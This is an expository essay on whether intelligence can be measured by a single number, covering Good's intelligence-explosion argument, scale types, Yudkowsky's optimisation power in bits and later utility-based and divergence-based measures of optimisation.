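# Can intelligence be measured by a single number? Optimisation power, speed and self-improvement

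## What a scale of intelligence would have to do

Arguments about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) often treat intelligence as a quantity that can rise or double. The best known concerns the intelligence explosion, a hypothetical process in which a machine improves its own design, uses the added ability to improve it again, and ends up far beyond any human. Whether that could happen depends on many facts about computers and research. It also depends on whether there is a quantity that grows in this process and, if so, what it is.

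A scalar measure is a rule that gives each system a single number. IQ is the familiar measure for humans. For minds in general, researchers have proposed several others, including processing speed, average success over all possible environments, and "optimisation power", which measures in bits how improbable an outcome a system can bring about. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) distinguishes "numerical intelligence", a score such as IQ, from "real" intelligence, which is what people would intuitively regard as intelligence.

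### Good's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than people are. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, spells out the reasoning. If people designed this machine, then a better designer can design a better machine, and the same applies to each successor.

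In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby. For a small percentage more money, they could reach the level of "the baby Newton and better". They could then teach the machine how it was constructed and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good places lizard, baby and Newton on a single scale and, if price measures distance, gives a rough idea of the gaps between them, with the gap from lizard to baby much larger than the gap from baby to Newton.

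The argument depends on what "better" means, and increasingly so as it goes on. A machine that beats everyone at every intellectual task is better than people by any standard, so no scale is needed at the start. But suppose the machine it designs is much better than its designer at proving theorems and a little worse at understanding conversation. We can't say whether the new machine is better overall until someone decides how to weigh theorems against conversation. Calling the whole sequence an explosion claims more than that each machine is better than the last, since a series of machines could improve forever by smaller and smaller steps. And the sequence continues only if each gain makes the next designer better at designing, which is a claim about causes and doesn't follow from any ranking.

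People on both sides of the debate have noticed that they are assuming intelligence is a quantity. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) notes that any claim of this type has to specify what is growing, and he reads Good as assuming an unambiguous concept of general intelligence that applies to machines. He grants the assumption for the sake of argument and attacks the predicted growth rates instead. Chalmers, who defends the argument, starts from the "simplifying assumption" that some measure assigns an intelligence value to arbitrary systems, though he later offers a version without it. Much of their dispute therefore relies on a scale that neither has constructed.

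### Agents, preferences and bits

Several of the proposed measures borrow their terms from decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices. An agent is anything that deliberates and acts, such as a traveller picking a holiday or, more loosely, a chess program picking a move. An outcome is how things stand afterwards, such as the traveller being in Cardiff. A preference ordering is the agent's ranking of which outcomes are better than others, but not by how much. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam.

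A probability distribution lists each possible outcome and its chance, and the chances add up to one. For a fair die, each face has a chance of one sixth.

A utility function attaches numbers to outcomes in such a way that the agent prefers whichever option has the higher expected value, meaning the average of the numbers weighted by their chances. The ranking of the three cities doesn't settle these numbers, because Bangkok might be nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to settle them using lotteries. Offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a ticket that may win Cardiff but otherwise means Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until the traveller no longer minds which. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to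 Cardiff. Put Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and Bangkok gets 3/4, which is also the expected value of the ticket:

1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4

Someone who instead sets Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 must set Bangkok at 4, because choosing the zero point and the unit fixes every other value. The numbers also can't be compared between agents. Two travellers with identical utilities may differ completely in how much they care, since one could long to visit Cardiff while the other finds it only the least bad option.

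In measuring intelligence, a bit is a unit of improbability, and each additional bit halves the probability. An event with probability 1/2 has one bit of improbability, an event with probability 1/4 has two, and three heads in a row, with probability 1/8, has three. In general, an event with probability *p* has −log₂ *p* bits, so a one-in-a-million event has about twenty.

### Kinds of scale

What we can infer from a number depends on how it was produced. The standard account comes from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for seven years whether human sensation can be measured, and its members ended as divided as they began, mostly over what "measurement" means. Stevens proposed that there are several kinds of measurement, distinguished by how far the numbers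 can be changed before the scale no longer serves its purpose.

Places in a race form an ordinal scale, which gives only rank. The places are the same whether the winner was ahead by a hundredth of a second or by a minute. Any numbering that keeps the order works equally well, so the finishers could be numbered 1, 2, 3 or 1, 7, 50. Stevens's own example of an ordinal scale is the hardness of minerals.

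On an interval scale, equal differences mean equal amounts, but the zero is a convention. Celsius is the usual example. The step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, and multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 converts a temperature to Fahrenheit without losing anything. Ratios of Celsius temperatures, however, are not meaningful. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out, an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30. On the Kelvin scale, which has a true zero, it is about a tenth hotter. Length is measured on a ratio scale, which also has a true zero, so "twice as long" means something and only the unit is open to choice.

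Stevens classed scales of intelligence as ordinal. He thought they "try to approximate interval scales", and that psychologists had no need to define zero intelligence. That is reasonable for comparing schoolchildren, but saying that a machine has become a thousand times more intelligent than a person requires a scale with a defined zero.

Treating an ordinal scale as more than a ranking makes conclusions depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Rescaling a measure, which means changing the distances between its values but keeping their order, can reverse a comparison. In an example from the encyclopedia entry on decision theory, one pair of options has ordinal values 2 and 4, which average 3, and another pair has 0 and 5, which average 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 leaves the four options in the same order, but the second pair now averages 5 and comes out ahead. Stevens knew that psychologists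 routinely averaged ordinal scores, and he didn't want to outlaw the practice because it often led to fruitful results. But he warned that such averages are wrong to the extent that the steps of the scale are unequal.

Whether progress looks explosive also depends on the scale. Suppose six machines, each designed by the one before, score 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. That looks like the beginning of an explosion. Replacing each score with its base-2 logarithm gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The machines and their order are the same, but the progress is now steady. Chalmers concedes that for any measure on which the argument for an explosion succeeds, there will almost certainly be a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. His remedy is to admit only measures that agree well enough with intuitive ones. But those intuitive measures must capture the size of differences in intelligence as well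 as their order. He describes superintelligence as being at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, and this comparison of two gaps has no meaning on an ordinal scale.

Thorstad's distinction between absolute and relative growth also depends on the type of scale. In absolute terms, a rise from 1 to 2 "units of intelligence" equals a rise from 2 to 3, while in relative terms it equals a rise from 2 to 4. Absolute growth therefore requires an interval scale, and relative growth, which people report in percentages, requires a ratio scale. Thorstad is generally willing to grant the concept of intelligence, but he makes an exception for the claim that machines are now thirty-three million times as intelligent as they were fifty years ago, and asks which notion of intelligence could make it true.

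### Total and partial orders

Even an ordinal scale makes the substantial assumption that any two things can be ranked, if only as equal. Given any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so a scalar measure always produces a ranking of this kind, called a total order. Many real rankings are partial orders, in which some pairs have no ranking. To take an example from the decision theory entry, it is far from obvious that anyone should be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty.

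Abilities easily give rise to partial orders. Suppose Ann scores 9 in mathematics and 4 in French, and Ben scores 6 and 8. Neither is simply the better pupil. With equal weights Ben leads, 7 to 6.5, but if mathematics counts double, Ann leads by about 7.3 to 6.7. One system dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and better on some. Carl, who scores 9 and 8, dominates both Ann and Ben, so he ranks first whatever the weights, as long as both subjects count. Good's ultraintelligent machine stands to people roughly as Carl stands to Ann and Ben, so Good's definition works without a scale, but comparing his later machines requires one.

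### Three questions for any measure

The steps of Good's argument suggest three things to ask of any number that someone offers as a measure of intelligence.

A scale of intelligence should rank systems correctly. At a minimum, if one system dominates another, it must not get the lower score. The test is less strict for pairs like Ann and Ben, because there may be no correct way to rank them. But a scale that put a mouse above a mathematician, or a pocket calculator above both, would be wrong.

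For the intervals on a scale of intelligence to mean anything, equal gaps should correspond to something outside the scale that is the same in each case. If a jump from 10 to 20 and a jump from 20 to 30 share only the arithmetic, words such as "accelerating" describe the numbering and not the machines.

Does a system's current score determine how fast it can improve itself? Self-improvement here means a system's contribution to making itself, or its successor, more capable. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) calls the issue one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment". Growth models with a single ability variable depend on the assumption that the variable's current value fixes those returns. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent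 systems. He considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument for an intelligence explosion and the most promising one to challenge. Returns might diminish, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers.

His version of the argument without intelligence replaces the general measure with a capacity G, defined so that gains in G bring proportionate or greater gains in the ability to create systems with G. It also includes some other capacity H that people care about and that rises when G does. G might be programming ability and H some particular kind of reasoning. This version does not need one scale covering all of intelligence. But G meets the requirement for self-improvement by definition, and it remains to be shown that some real capacity behaves like G.

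A measure can rank systems well without predicting how much they will improve. Suppose three chess programs are rated on an ideal scale, where the higher-rated program always wins more of its games and a gap of 100 points always means the same share of wins. Anvil, rated 1,700, follows rules that its programmers wrote and will play exactly the same way next year. Birch, rated 1,500, is a weaker program of the same sort. Comet is also rated 1,500, but it learns by playing against itself and gains 300 points a week. The rating ranks all three correctly and its intervals are meaningful, but it doesn't distinguish Birch, which will stay at 1,500, from Comet, which will overtake Anvil within a week.

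Chess strength alone may be too narrow a measure of intelligence, but if the measure also includes the ability to learn, somebody has to decide how much learning counts. A measure meant to forecast improvement should rank a beginner that learns quickly above Anvil, even though Anvil would win every game between them today. It would then forecast better but describe present ability worse. Two numbers, a rating and a rate of learning, would describe these programs without that trade-off. Even the rate of learning may not be a property of Comet alone, since its gain of 300 points a week could depend on how much computing time its owners are willing to pay for.

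## Optimisation power in bits

In *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky measures an optimiser's power by how rare results at least as good as the one it achieved are. This measure needs no test questions or comparison with people. An optimiser, in his sense, is anything that steers events towards outcomes that rank high in some preference ordering, whether a person, a program or natural selection. His example of a result is a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost any other arrangement of those atoms would be undriveable, and most of the driveable ones would be worse cars.

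He sets the measure out most fully in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). The calculation needs a preference ordering and a weight for every possible outcome. If there are finitely many outcomes and no reason to favour any of them, simple counting will do. Yudkowsky reads the weights as the probabilities of the outcomes if no optimiser had acted, which makes them a baseline distribution. Take the outcome that the agent achieved, add up the baseline probabilities of all outcomes that rank equal or higher, and convert the total to bits:

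optimisation power = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as the one achieved)

The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable, because many achievements are extremely improbable. Someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries to produce a Shakespeare play.

The formula uses only the agent's ranking of outcomes, yet its result is in bits, a unit with a fixed meaning. Yudkowsky wanted this because he hoped to compare minds with different goals. He points out in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) that average utility can't do that, because the zero point and unit of a utility function are arbitrary. He also wanted to avoid anything like an IQ test, and compares using one to designing the first aeroplane with a "Fly-Q" test standardised on pigeons.

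Bits of optimisation power were meant to measure only part of intelligence. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which also includes the resources an agent uses and the range of problems it can handle.

### Twenty switches

Suppose a board has 20 switches and an agent prefers to have as many on as possible. The board can be in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states. The agent leaves 18 switches on. One state has all 20 on, 20 states have 19 on, and 190 have 18 on, so 211 states are at least as good as the result. That is about one state in 4,970, or 12.3 bits of optimisation power.

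Now suppose each switch has a spring that leaves it on with probability 0.9 anyway. The chance of finding at least 18 on is then about 0.68, and the same result scores 0.56 bits.

| Switches on | Bits if each is on with probability 0.5 | Bits if each is on with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| 15 | 5.6 | 0.02 |
| 18 | 12.3 | 0.56 |
| 19 | 15.6 | 1.35 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 3.04 |

With the even baseline, going from 19 switches to 20 adds 4.4 bits, while going from 10 to 11 adds only half a bit, even though the agent may value both steps equally. An agent that wanted the switches off would score almost nothing for a board with 18 on.

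The combined score for two boards also depends on how the agent's preferences combine them, even when the boards don't affect each other. If the agent leaves 18 switches on at each board, the separate scores add up to 24.6 bits. If the pair is treated as one board with 40 switches, and the agent still prefers more on, the score is 23.4 bits. It is lower because 20 on one board and 16 on the other now counts as just as good as 18 and 18, so the target contains 102,091 states instead of 211 × 211 = 44,521. An agent that judged every pair by its worse board would get the full 24.6 bits for 18 and 18.

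### Entropy and message length

In information theory, entropy is uncertainty about the state of a system, measured in bits. A random board has 20 bits of entropy. If we know only that the board is in one of the best 211 states, 7.7 bits remain. The reduction of 12.3 bits equals the agent's score. Yudkowsky therefore describes optimisation power as negative entropy relative to a preference ordering.

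An agent can lower entropy in the things it cares about without breaking the second law of thermodynamics, by which total physical entropy doesn't fall, as long as entropy rises in the things it doesn't care about. In Yudkowsky's example, a single switch decides whether the world is saved or destroyed, and nobody knows its position. Forcing it to "saved" removes one bit of uncertainty, and under the second law that bit must go somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat that nobody cares about. An agent that cared about every photon as much as about the switch could never reduce the total entropy of the things it cared about.

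To measure optimisation power in bits, we have to know what the agent wants. A random-looking string of 30 coin flips scores 30 bits if some mind wanted exactly that string. The economist Robin Hanson made the general point in the comments on *Optimization* that unless we limit the preferences we consider, we can explain any behaviour as the optimisation of something.

Yudkowsky's answer is to count the bits needed to state the explanation. The aim is to describe events in as short a message as possible. The message may include what a mind wants and how powerful it is, but this helps only if it shortens the rest of the message by more than its own length. For the coin, stating the goal takes as many bits as sending the 30 results, so the message gets no shorter. For the switches, it might take 50 bits to say "this agent turns switches on and usually manages 18 or more". If the best 211 states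 turn up equally often, each board then takes 7.7 bits to describe instead of 20, so including the explanation makes the whole message shorter from the fifth board onward.

A goal also has to predict more than a simpler explanation does. If a coin always lands heads, "it always lands heads" predicts as much as "it wants to land heads". Goals are most useful when we can predict the end of a process but not the steps. Someone playing against Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would have found it much easier to predict its victory than its moves. A mind that could fully simulate a human brain might not need goals to predict what the person would do. Yudkowsky therefore accepts that the test depends partly on what the observer knows.

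He also says that the score "plugs directly into Bayesian updating", because highly optimised events are strong evidence of an optimiser. One reader of the essay objected that this repeats a familiar mistake in statistics. The score is based on the chance of a result *at least* this good, whereas evidence depends on the chance of *this* result with and without an optimiser. If every optimiser we might meet would reach at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance alone would do this well only once in 1,024 tries. I think we should stop using the score as a measure of evidence.

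Optimisation power in bits can still measure achievement, because even when we know that an agent produced a result, we can ask how rare such results are.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns a similar idea into a formal measure of how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does. In one example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Assuming that the mouse wants cheese improves the predictions by 0.28 bits per choice. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score a full bit, and so would one that always ran away from it, since its behaviour is just as predictable from the goal. Larger decision problems allow higher scores, so a high score may partly reflect the size of the problem. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) denies that anyone can measure goal-directedness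 objectively.

### The choice of baseline

The two columns of the switch table give very different scores for the same board, and we can't always tell which to use by observing the board more carefully. If springs hold the switches on, 0.9 seems right. But if a caretaker turns most of them on every morning, he is an optimiser too, so a baseline with no optimisers would leave him out and the agent would get credit for his work.

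Outside puzzles and games, the possible outcomes are hard to list. A reader of Yudkowsky's economic essay pointed out that real solutions are not discrete, so we can't simply count them, and asked how he would weight them. Yudkowsky takes random selection as his base case, but what "random" means depends on what is being selected. For example, a random arrangement of atoms almost never yields a car, a random arrangement of car parts does so more often, and a random choice from a car dealer's catalogue always does.

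The size of the space can inflate a score as well. Suppose an agent has to print the smallest whole number it can, and prints 0. This scores 33 bits if the printer is limited to ten digits and 66 if it is limited to twenty, although the task is no harder. Another reader made the same complaint about data compression, arguing that finding a short program that reproduces the human genome is probably equally hard whether the candidate programs are limited to one gigabyte or ten.

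Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate exact optimisation power for most real problems. He compares it to exact Bayesian updating, which is also infeasible but gives practical methods something to approximate. The comparison helps with the difficulty of the calculation, but less with the choice of baseline. People with different Bayesian priors usually move closer together as they see more evidence, but two people who disagree about whether to count atoms or car parts can both know everything about the Corolla and still give it different scores.

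Sometimes the baseline is obvious. In best-of-*n* sampling, where a language model writes *n* answers and a scoring program keeps the best, the baseline is the model without the selection step. The best of 16 answers falls, on average, in about the top 6 per cent, which is worth roughly four bits. Researchers in this area more often report the divergence between the distributions of answers with and without selection, which reflects how far selection shifts the whole distribution. According to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), recent proofs show that this divergence is at most log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 2.6 bits for 16 answers. The score is still relative to the model, so an answer of the same quality scores fewer bits when the starting model is better.

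Another problem is how to remove the agent from the baseline. Suppose a friend is driving you to an airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict the turns, but you expect to arrive. To score the friend's driving, we might compare it with random turns at every junction. Your actual beliefs don't supply that comparison, because if you imagine the friend turning left instead of right, you assume there is a good reason for the turn and still expect to reach the airport. To get the baseline, you have to forget that the driver has a destination while remembering the streets, the car and the traffic. That is easy enough in this case, but a general rule for doing it would first have to identify the agent, so we couldn't use the measure to find agents.

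*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) similarly concludes that, for nearly any system with inputs and outputs, whether it meaningfully has a goal depends on an arbitrary choice of reference point.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) avoids having to pick a baseline. The paper studies what happens when a powerful agent pursues a slightly wrong version of human values. It represents optimising power by a number *k* that acts on an initial distribution. At *k* = 0 the distribution is unchanged, and as *k* grows without limit, the probability gathers on the outcomes the agent values most. The paper calls an agent's values catastrophic only if the result is terrible for every initial distribution, so the definition doesn't depend on a particular baseline. This works because the definition concerns the limit of unlimited power, but at finite levels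 *k* has no common unit. One of the paper's optimisers shifts probability towards better states gradually, while another jumps straight to the best state as soon as *k* is above zero, so *k* = 1 can mean a slight improvement or complete success.

### Rare results from simple programs

Even with an agreed baseline, a rare result may be easy to produce. Toby, a reader of Yudkowsky's essay, compared two tasks. In the first, a program must output 10 million bits with no two neighbouring bits different. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the 10 million bits must form an MP3 file of a pleasant song. Far more strings qualify, so success scores less. Yet a few lines of code can solve the first task, while the second seems to need something much more like intelligence.

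Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because people see the short program at once. Someone who could only submit random strings to a tester, and hear "right" or "wrong", would find it harder than the song. He concluded that Toby was measuring something else, which he called impressiveness. People judge a solution by how hard it is for them to find, so they give little credit to an answer that comes easily, even if a chimpanzee or a snail might never find it. He thought this helped explain why people in 2008 could say that AI had made no progress, because the programs of the time failed to find even the solutions that people consider obvious. Measuring impressiveness would require a description of how humans search for solutions, so he preferred to start with optimisation power and build the more complicated notion from it.

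Another reader thought that the random tester changed the problem. If the tester gave marks for getting closer, the string of identical bits would again be much easier than the song. The comments on Stuart Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) contain a cleaner version of the objection, which compares two tasks where a random guess is equally likely to succeed. In one, a program gets two numbers and must find what to add to the first to get the second, which takes one subtraction. In the other, it gets a logical formula and must find which variables to set to true so that the whole formula is true, a problem for which computer scientists then knew no fast general method. A pocket calculator that does the first task scores as many bits as a machine that does the second quickly, though such a machine would transform computer science.

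The first test for a scale of intelligence was whether it orders minds correctly. Even if the score correctly measures how small the target was, as Yudkowsky can say, people would want to know how impressive these two machines are, and he gives no formula for impressiveness.

### Wealth and modest aims

A score also depends on the agent's circumstances. In another example from the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, a village idiot learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He then scores more bits than Einstein because he can bring about outcomes that Einstein can't, but nobody would call him more intelligent. A brilliant program on a computer with no network connection, no robot arm and nobody to talk to can't steer anything, so it scores zero.

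Armstrong, a researcher who has written several critiques of the measure, doesn't mind this much. An idiot king does have more power than a brilliant peasant, and power may be what matters for some purposes, such as judging how dangerous a system is. Yudkowsky told Hanson that he didn't equate intelligence with bits in any one domain. Both replies are reasonable, but under either one the score is no longer a direct measure of intelligence.

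An agent's goal also limits its score. Suppose an AI's only goal is that a certain coin doesn't land heads on its next flip. A reader imagined it vaporising the coin and then building a vast structure around the sun to power its search for any sign that the coin had survived. Its score can't exceed about one bit, because a coin left alone would have met the goal half the time. If the same machine's goal were to have 20 switches on, it could score 20 bits. So the measure can give two equally capable systems very different scores because one has a goal that is easier to meet. Giving both the same set of tasks would remove that difference, but someone would have to choose the tasks.

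### How rare and how good

Armstrong also objected that the score measures how hard a solution is to find but not how good it is. If an AI's solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the best human one but only slightly better, he sees no reason to fear the AI. One reply was that this is a fact about the problem, not a flaw in the measure. If half of all possible plans have a 99 per cent chance of success, a single bit of optimisation gets you one of them, and another hundred bits can add very little. That seems right, but it means that bits don't measure how much difference an optimiser will make, even to itself.

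Uncertain results make the problem worse. Armstrong takes eight equally likely states, worth 0 to 7 to the agent. Reaching the state worth 7 scores three bits, the one worth 6 scores two, and the one worth 4 scores one. An even chance of 7 or 4 averages two bits, the same as reaching 6 for certain. If the value of the best state rises from 7 to ten trillion, the scores stay the same because the order of the states hasn't changed, but the gamble is now enormously better than a certain 6. If the value of the second-best state then rises to just under ten trillion, the certain result becomes far better than the gamble, and the scores still don't change.

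If we treat every gamble as an outcome in its own right and spread the baseline evenly over all of them, getting the best state for certain becomes a single point among infinitely many. Its baseline probability is zero, so its score is infinite. One commenter answered that nobody in the real world gets absolute certainty, but Armstrong had already pointed out that results close enough to certainty can still have scores as high as you like. A preference ordering over the eight states doesn't contain the information needed to rank gambles. Yudkowsky had made this point in 2008, when he suggested switching to a utility function for such cases.

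### Deep Blue's games

Suppose that random legal moves would beat a certain opponent once in 2¹⁰⁰ games. Deep Blue scores 100 bits each time it beats that opponent, so 50 wins, treated as independent tasks, score 5,000 bits, even though it hasn't become any better at chess. Yudkowsky notes this oddity and describes two ways to count. The programmers' work counts as a single effort, however many games Deep Blue plays, while the program's own work counts in every game, because it has to search for good moves each time. He adds that when people can see an obvious program that produces many solutions, all the solutions together won't impress them more than writing the program would.

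A later commenter had the same worry about a machine that solves a puzzle with eight positions. The machine scores three bits for solving the puzzle once and six for solving it twice. The commenter proposed using the total to measure the optimisation a system has exerted, and the expected score on one occasion to measure its power. With this change, Deep Blue's rating no longer rises just because it keeps playing. This still requires deciding what counts as one occasion, which is easy for chess games but much harder for a scientist's career.

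The two ways of counting bits become harder to separate when a machine designs its own successor. Suppose it scores 200 bits by finding a design that a random choice among possible designs would match only once in 2²⁰⁰ tries. The successor then wins 50 chess games and scores 5,000 bits. If we also credit those bits to the designer, we count them twice, and the designer's score keeps rising while it does nothing. If we don't, the designer's 200 bits measure how rare the new design was, but not how good the successor is at designing.

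## Two repairs: the size of gains and the cost of search

The bit measure scores a result only by its rarity. Armstrong objected that it ignores how much better the result is than the alternatives. It also ignores the resources the agent used to find the result. Researchers have tried to account for both.

### A measure that prefers the worse plan

Suppose four outcomes are equally likely if nobody acts, and an agent values them at 0, 1, 2 and 100. They score 0, 0.42, 1 and 2 bits. A cautious plan leads to the outcome worth 2 for certain, so it scores 1 bit. A bold plan has a 40 per cent chance of the outcome worth 100 and a 60 per cent chance of the one worth 0. It averages 0.8 bits, although its expected utility is 40, twenty times that of the cautious plan.

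Since the zero point of a utility function is arbitrary, "twenty times" means little by itself. A safer comparison is with doing nothing, which has an expected utility of 25.75. The bold plan improves on that, and the cautious plan is far worse. But doing nothing averages 0.85 bits, so the measure ranks the cautious plan first, doing nothing second and the bold plan last, the reverse of the agent's own ranking.

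*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) tries to account for the size of gains by replacing the baseline probability of doing at least as well with the share of baseline expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, counting utility upwards from the worst outcome. The bold plan now scores higher, with 0.017 bits to the cautious plan's 0.014. But the score also depends on the worst outcome on the list, even if that outcome can't happen. If a fifth outcome worth minus one million is added, with no chance of occurring, the cautious plan leads again, by 1 bit to 0.8. Measured from so low a starting point, the other four outcomes are almost equally valuable, so the formula returns nearly the original bits, rather than driving scores towards zero as the post describes.

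The same post examines John Wentworth's idea of turning a utility function into a code. Each outcome gets a probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility, and more likely outcomes get shorter code words. One more unit of utility shortens the message by one bit, so maximising expected utility is the same as minimising expected message length. These bits are just units of utility, though, so doubling every utility doubles the number of bits without changing the agent's preferences.

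### Six requirements

A sequel, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), starts from the other end and lists what a good measure should do. The measure has three inputs: the baseline distribution of outcomes, the distribution that results from the agent's action, and the agent's utility function. There are six formal requirements:

1. Continuity: small changes in the inputs make only small changes in the score.
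2. Invariance under positive scaling: multiplying every utility by the same positive number doesn't change the score.
3. Invariance under translation: adding the same number to every utility doesn't change it either.
4. Zero for unchanged expected utility: an action that leaves expected utility at its baseline level scores nothing.
5. Strict monotonicity: an action with higher expected utility gets a higher score.
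6. Convex-linearity: if a coin toss decides between two actions, the score is the average of their two scores, and the same goes for other odds.

A seventh, informal requirement is that the measure be "interesting and not weird". It should lead to insights that would be hard to reach by thinking about utilities directly.

Yudkowsky's measure meets only the two invariance requirements and convex-linearity. The four outcomes show how it fails the others. Doing nothing scores 0.85 bits instead of zero, and the plan with the higher expected utility scores lower. The score can also change abruptly. If the outcome worth 1 gradually becomes more valuable, the cautious plan scores 1 bit until the two outcomes tie at 2, then drops to 0.42 bits.

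The main result, Proposition 1, is that a measure meets all six requirements only if it has this form:

score = (expected utility after the action − baseline expected utility) ÷ unit

The unit can depend on the baseline and the utility function but not on the action. So a measure that meets all six requirements is expected utility on a chosen scale.

The proof is short. By convex-linearity, every outcome has a score of its own, and an action's score is the average of these, weighted by the chances of the outcomes. By strict monotonicity, the averages rank all gambles exactly as expected utility does. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem says that two sets of numbers that rank every gamble alike can differ only in their zero point and unit, so the outcome scores must be the agent's own utilities on another scale. The invariance requirements make this scale the same whichever version of the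 utility function we start from. Requiring zero for unchanged expected utility puts its zero at the baseline level. That leaves only the unit, which can be anything positive that varies continuously with the baseline and the utilities. (Agents that are indifferent between all outcomes have to be left out, since nothing they do can change their expected utility.)

One reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested using the standard deviation of utility under the baseline, its typical spread around the average, as the unit. For the four outcomes it is about 42.9, so the bold plan scores 0.33 and the cautious one −0.55, which is the right order. The same reader also suggested using the gap between the baseline expected utility and the utility of the best possible outcome, so that the best outcome always scores 1.

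As long as every outcome has some chance under the baseline, both units satisfy the six requirements, but they can give very different distances. Suppose one agent makes certain of winning a game it would otherwise win half the time, and another makes certain of winning a lottery with odds of one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. In standard deviations, the first scores 1 and the second about 1,024. In the other unit, both score 1, and in Yudkowsky's bits they score 1 and 20. The requirements were meant to produce a measure that didn't depend on an arbitrary choice of unit, but they leave that choice open.

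*Optimisation Measures* treats the proposition as fairly strong evidence that no measure can meet the six formal requirements and also be interesting, but allows that some subtle choice of unit might still work. A reader questioned the requirements. Suppose someone who wants only money can take a menial job or rob somebody at gunpoint and get away with it, and the job pays more. Strict monotonicity gives the job the higher score, though the robbery may be much harder. One reply was that perhaps only useful optimisation should count. If so, the score measures what an agent gains. Yudkowsky's bits were supposed to measure how hard the result was to reach, and the robbery example shows that a single number can't always measure both gain and difficulty.

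MacDermott and colleagues' measure also uses a utility function without depending on its zero point or unit. It models behaviour with an adjustable level of rationality, so doubling the utilities only halves the level that fits best. But it measures evidence that an agent has a goal. In one experiment, an agent crosses a grid to a goal area, and the score of the best route falls as that area grows from one square to four, because success becomes weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

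### The least disturbance

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested a measure that gives up convex-linearity, and *Optimisation Measures* works out the details. An action's disturbance is how far it moves the distribution of outcomes from the baseline, whether or not anyone likes the change. The action's score is the smallest disturbance that could have achieved at least the same expected utility. Someone who disrupts a whole city to find a parking space gets credit only for the small disturbance needed to find one.

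The post measures disturbance by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Imagine recording outcomes in a code that gives the shortest words to the likeliest outcomes. If the outcomes come from one distribution and the code was built for another, the messages are longer than they need to be, and the divergence is the average number of extra bits. With *p* for the baseline, *q* for the distribution the agent produces and *r* for any distribution with at least as much expected utility as *q*, the score for an improvement is:

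score = the smallest value of D(*p* ‖ *r*)

Here D(*p* ‖ *r*) is the number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes from *p* using a code built for *r*. If expected utility falls, the score is negative, and its size is the smallest disturbance that would restore expected utility to its original level.

In the example with four outcomes, the bold plan scores about 0.07 bits, doing nothing scores zero and the cautious plan scores −0.40 bits, so the measure ranks them correctly. The bold plan's score is low because raising expected utility from 25.75 to 40 only requires increasing the chance of the best outcome from 25 per cent to about 39 per cent.

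The scores depend little on the size of the gains. If the value of the best outcome rises from 100 to a trillion, the bold plan's score rises only from 0.067 bits to 0.072. Utilities determine which of an agent's plans ranks higher, but the score still measures how far the probabilities have moved. A plan that guarantees the best outcome scores infinitely many bits, because a code built for that plan has no codewords for the other three outcomes. If we measure the divergence in the other direction, the same plan scores 2 bits, as it did in Yudkowsky's measure. The post allows for other measures of disturbance.

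In that other direction, the Boltzmann optimiser, which Cross and colleagues use as an example, reaches a given expected utility with the least disturbance. It multiplies each outcome's baseline probability by *e*^(*k* × utility) and then rescales the results to add up to one. A *k* of about 0.0067 is enough to match the bold plan. Doubling all the agent's utilities halves *k* but leaves the disturbance at about 0.07 bits, so disturbance, unlike *k*, has a fixed unit.

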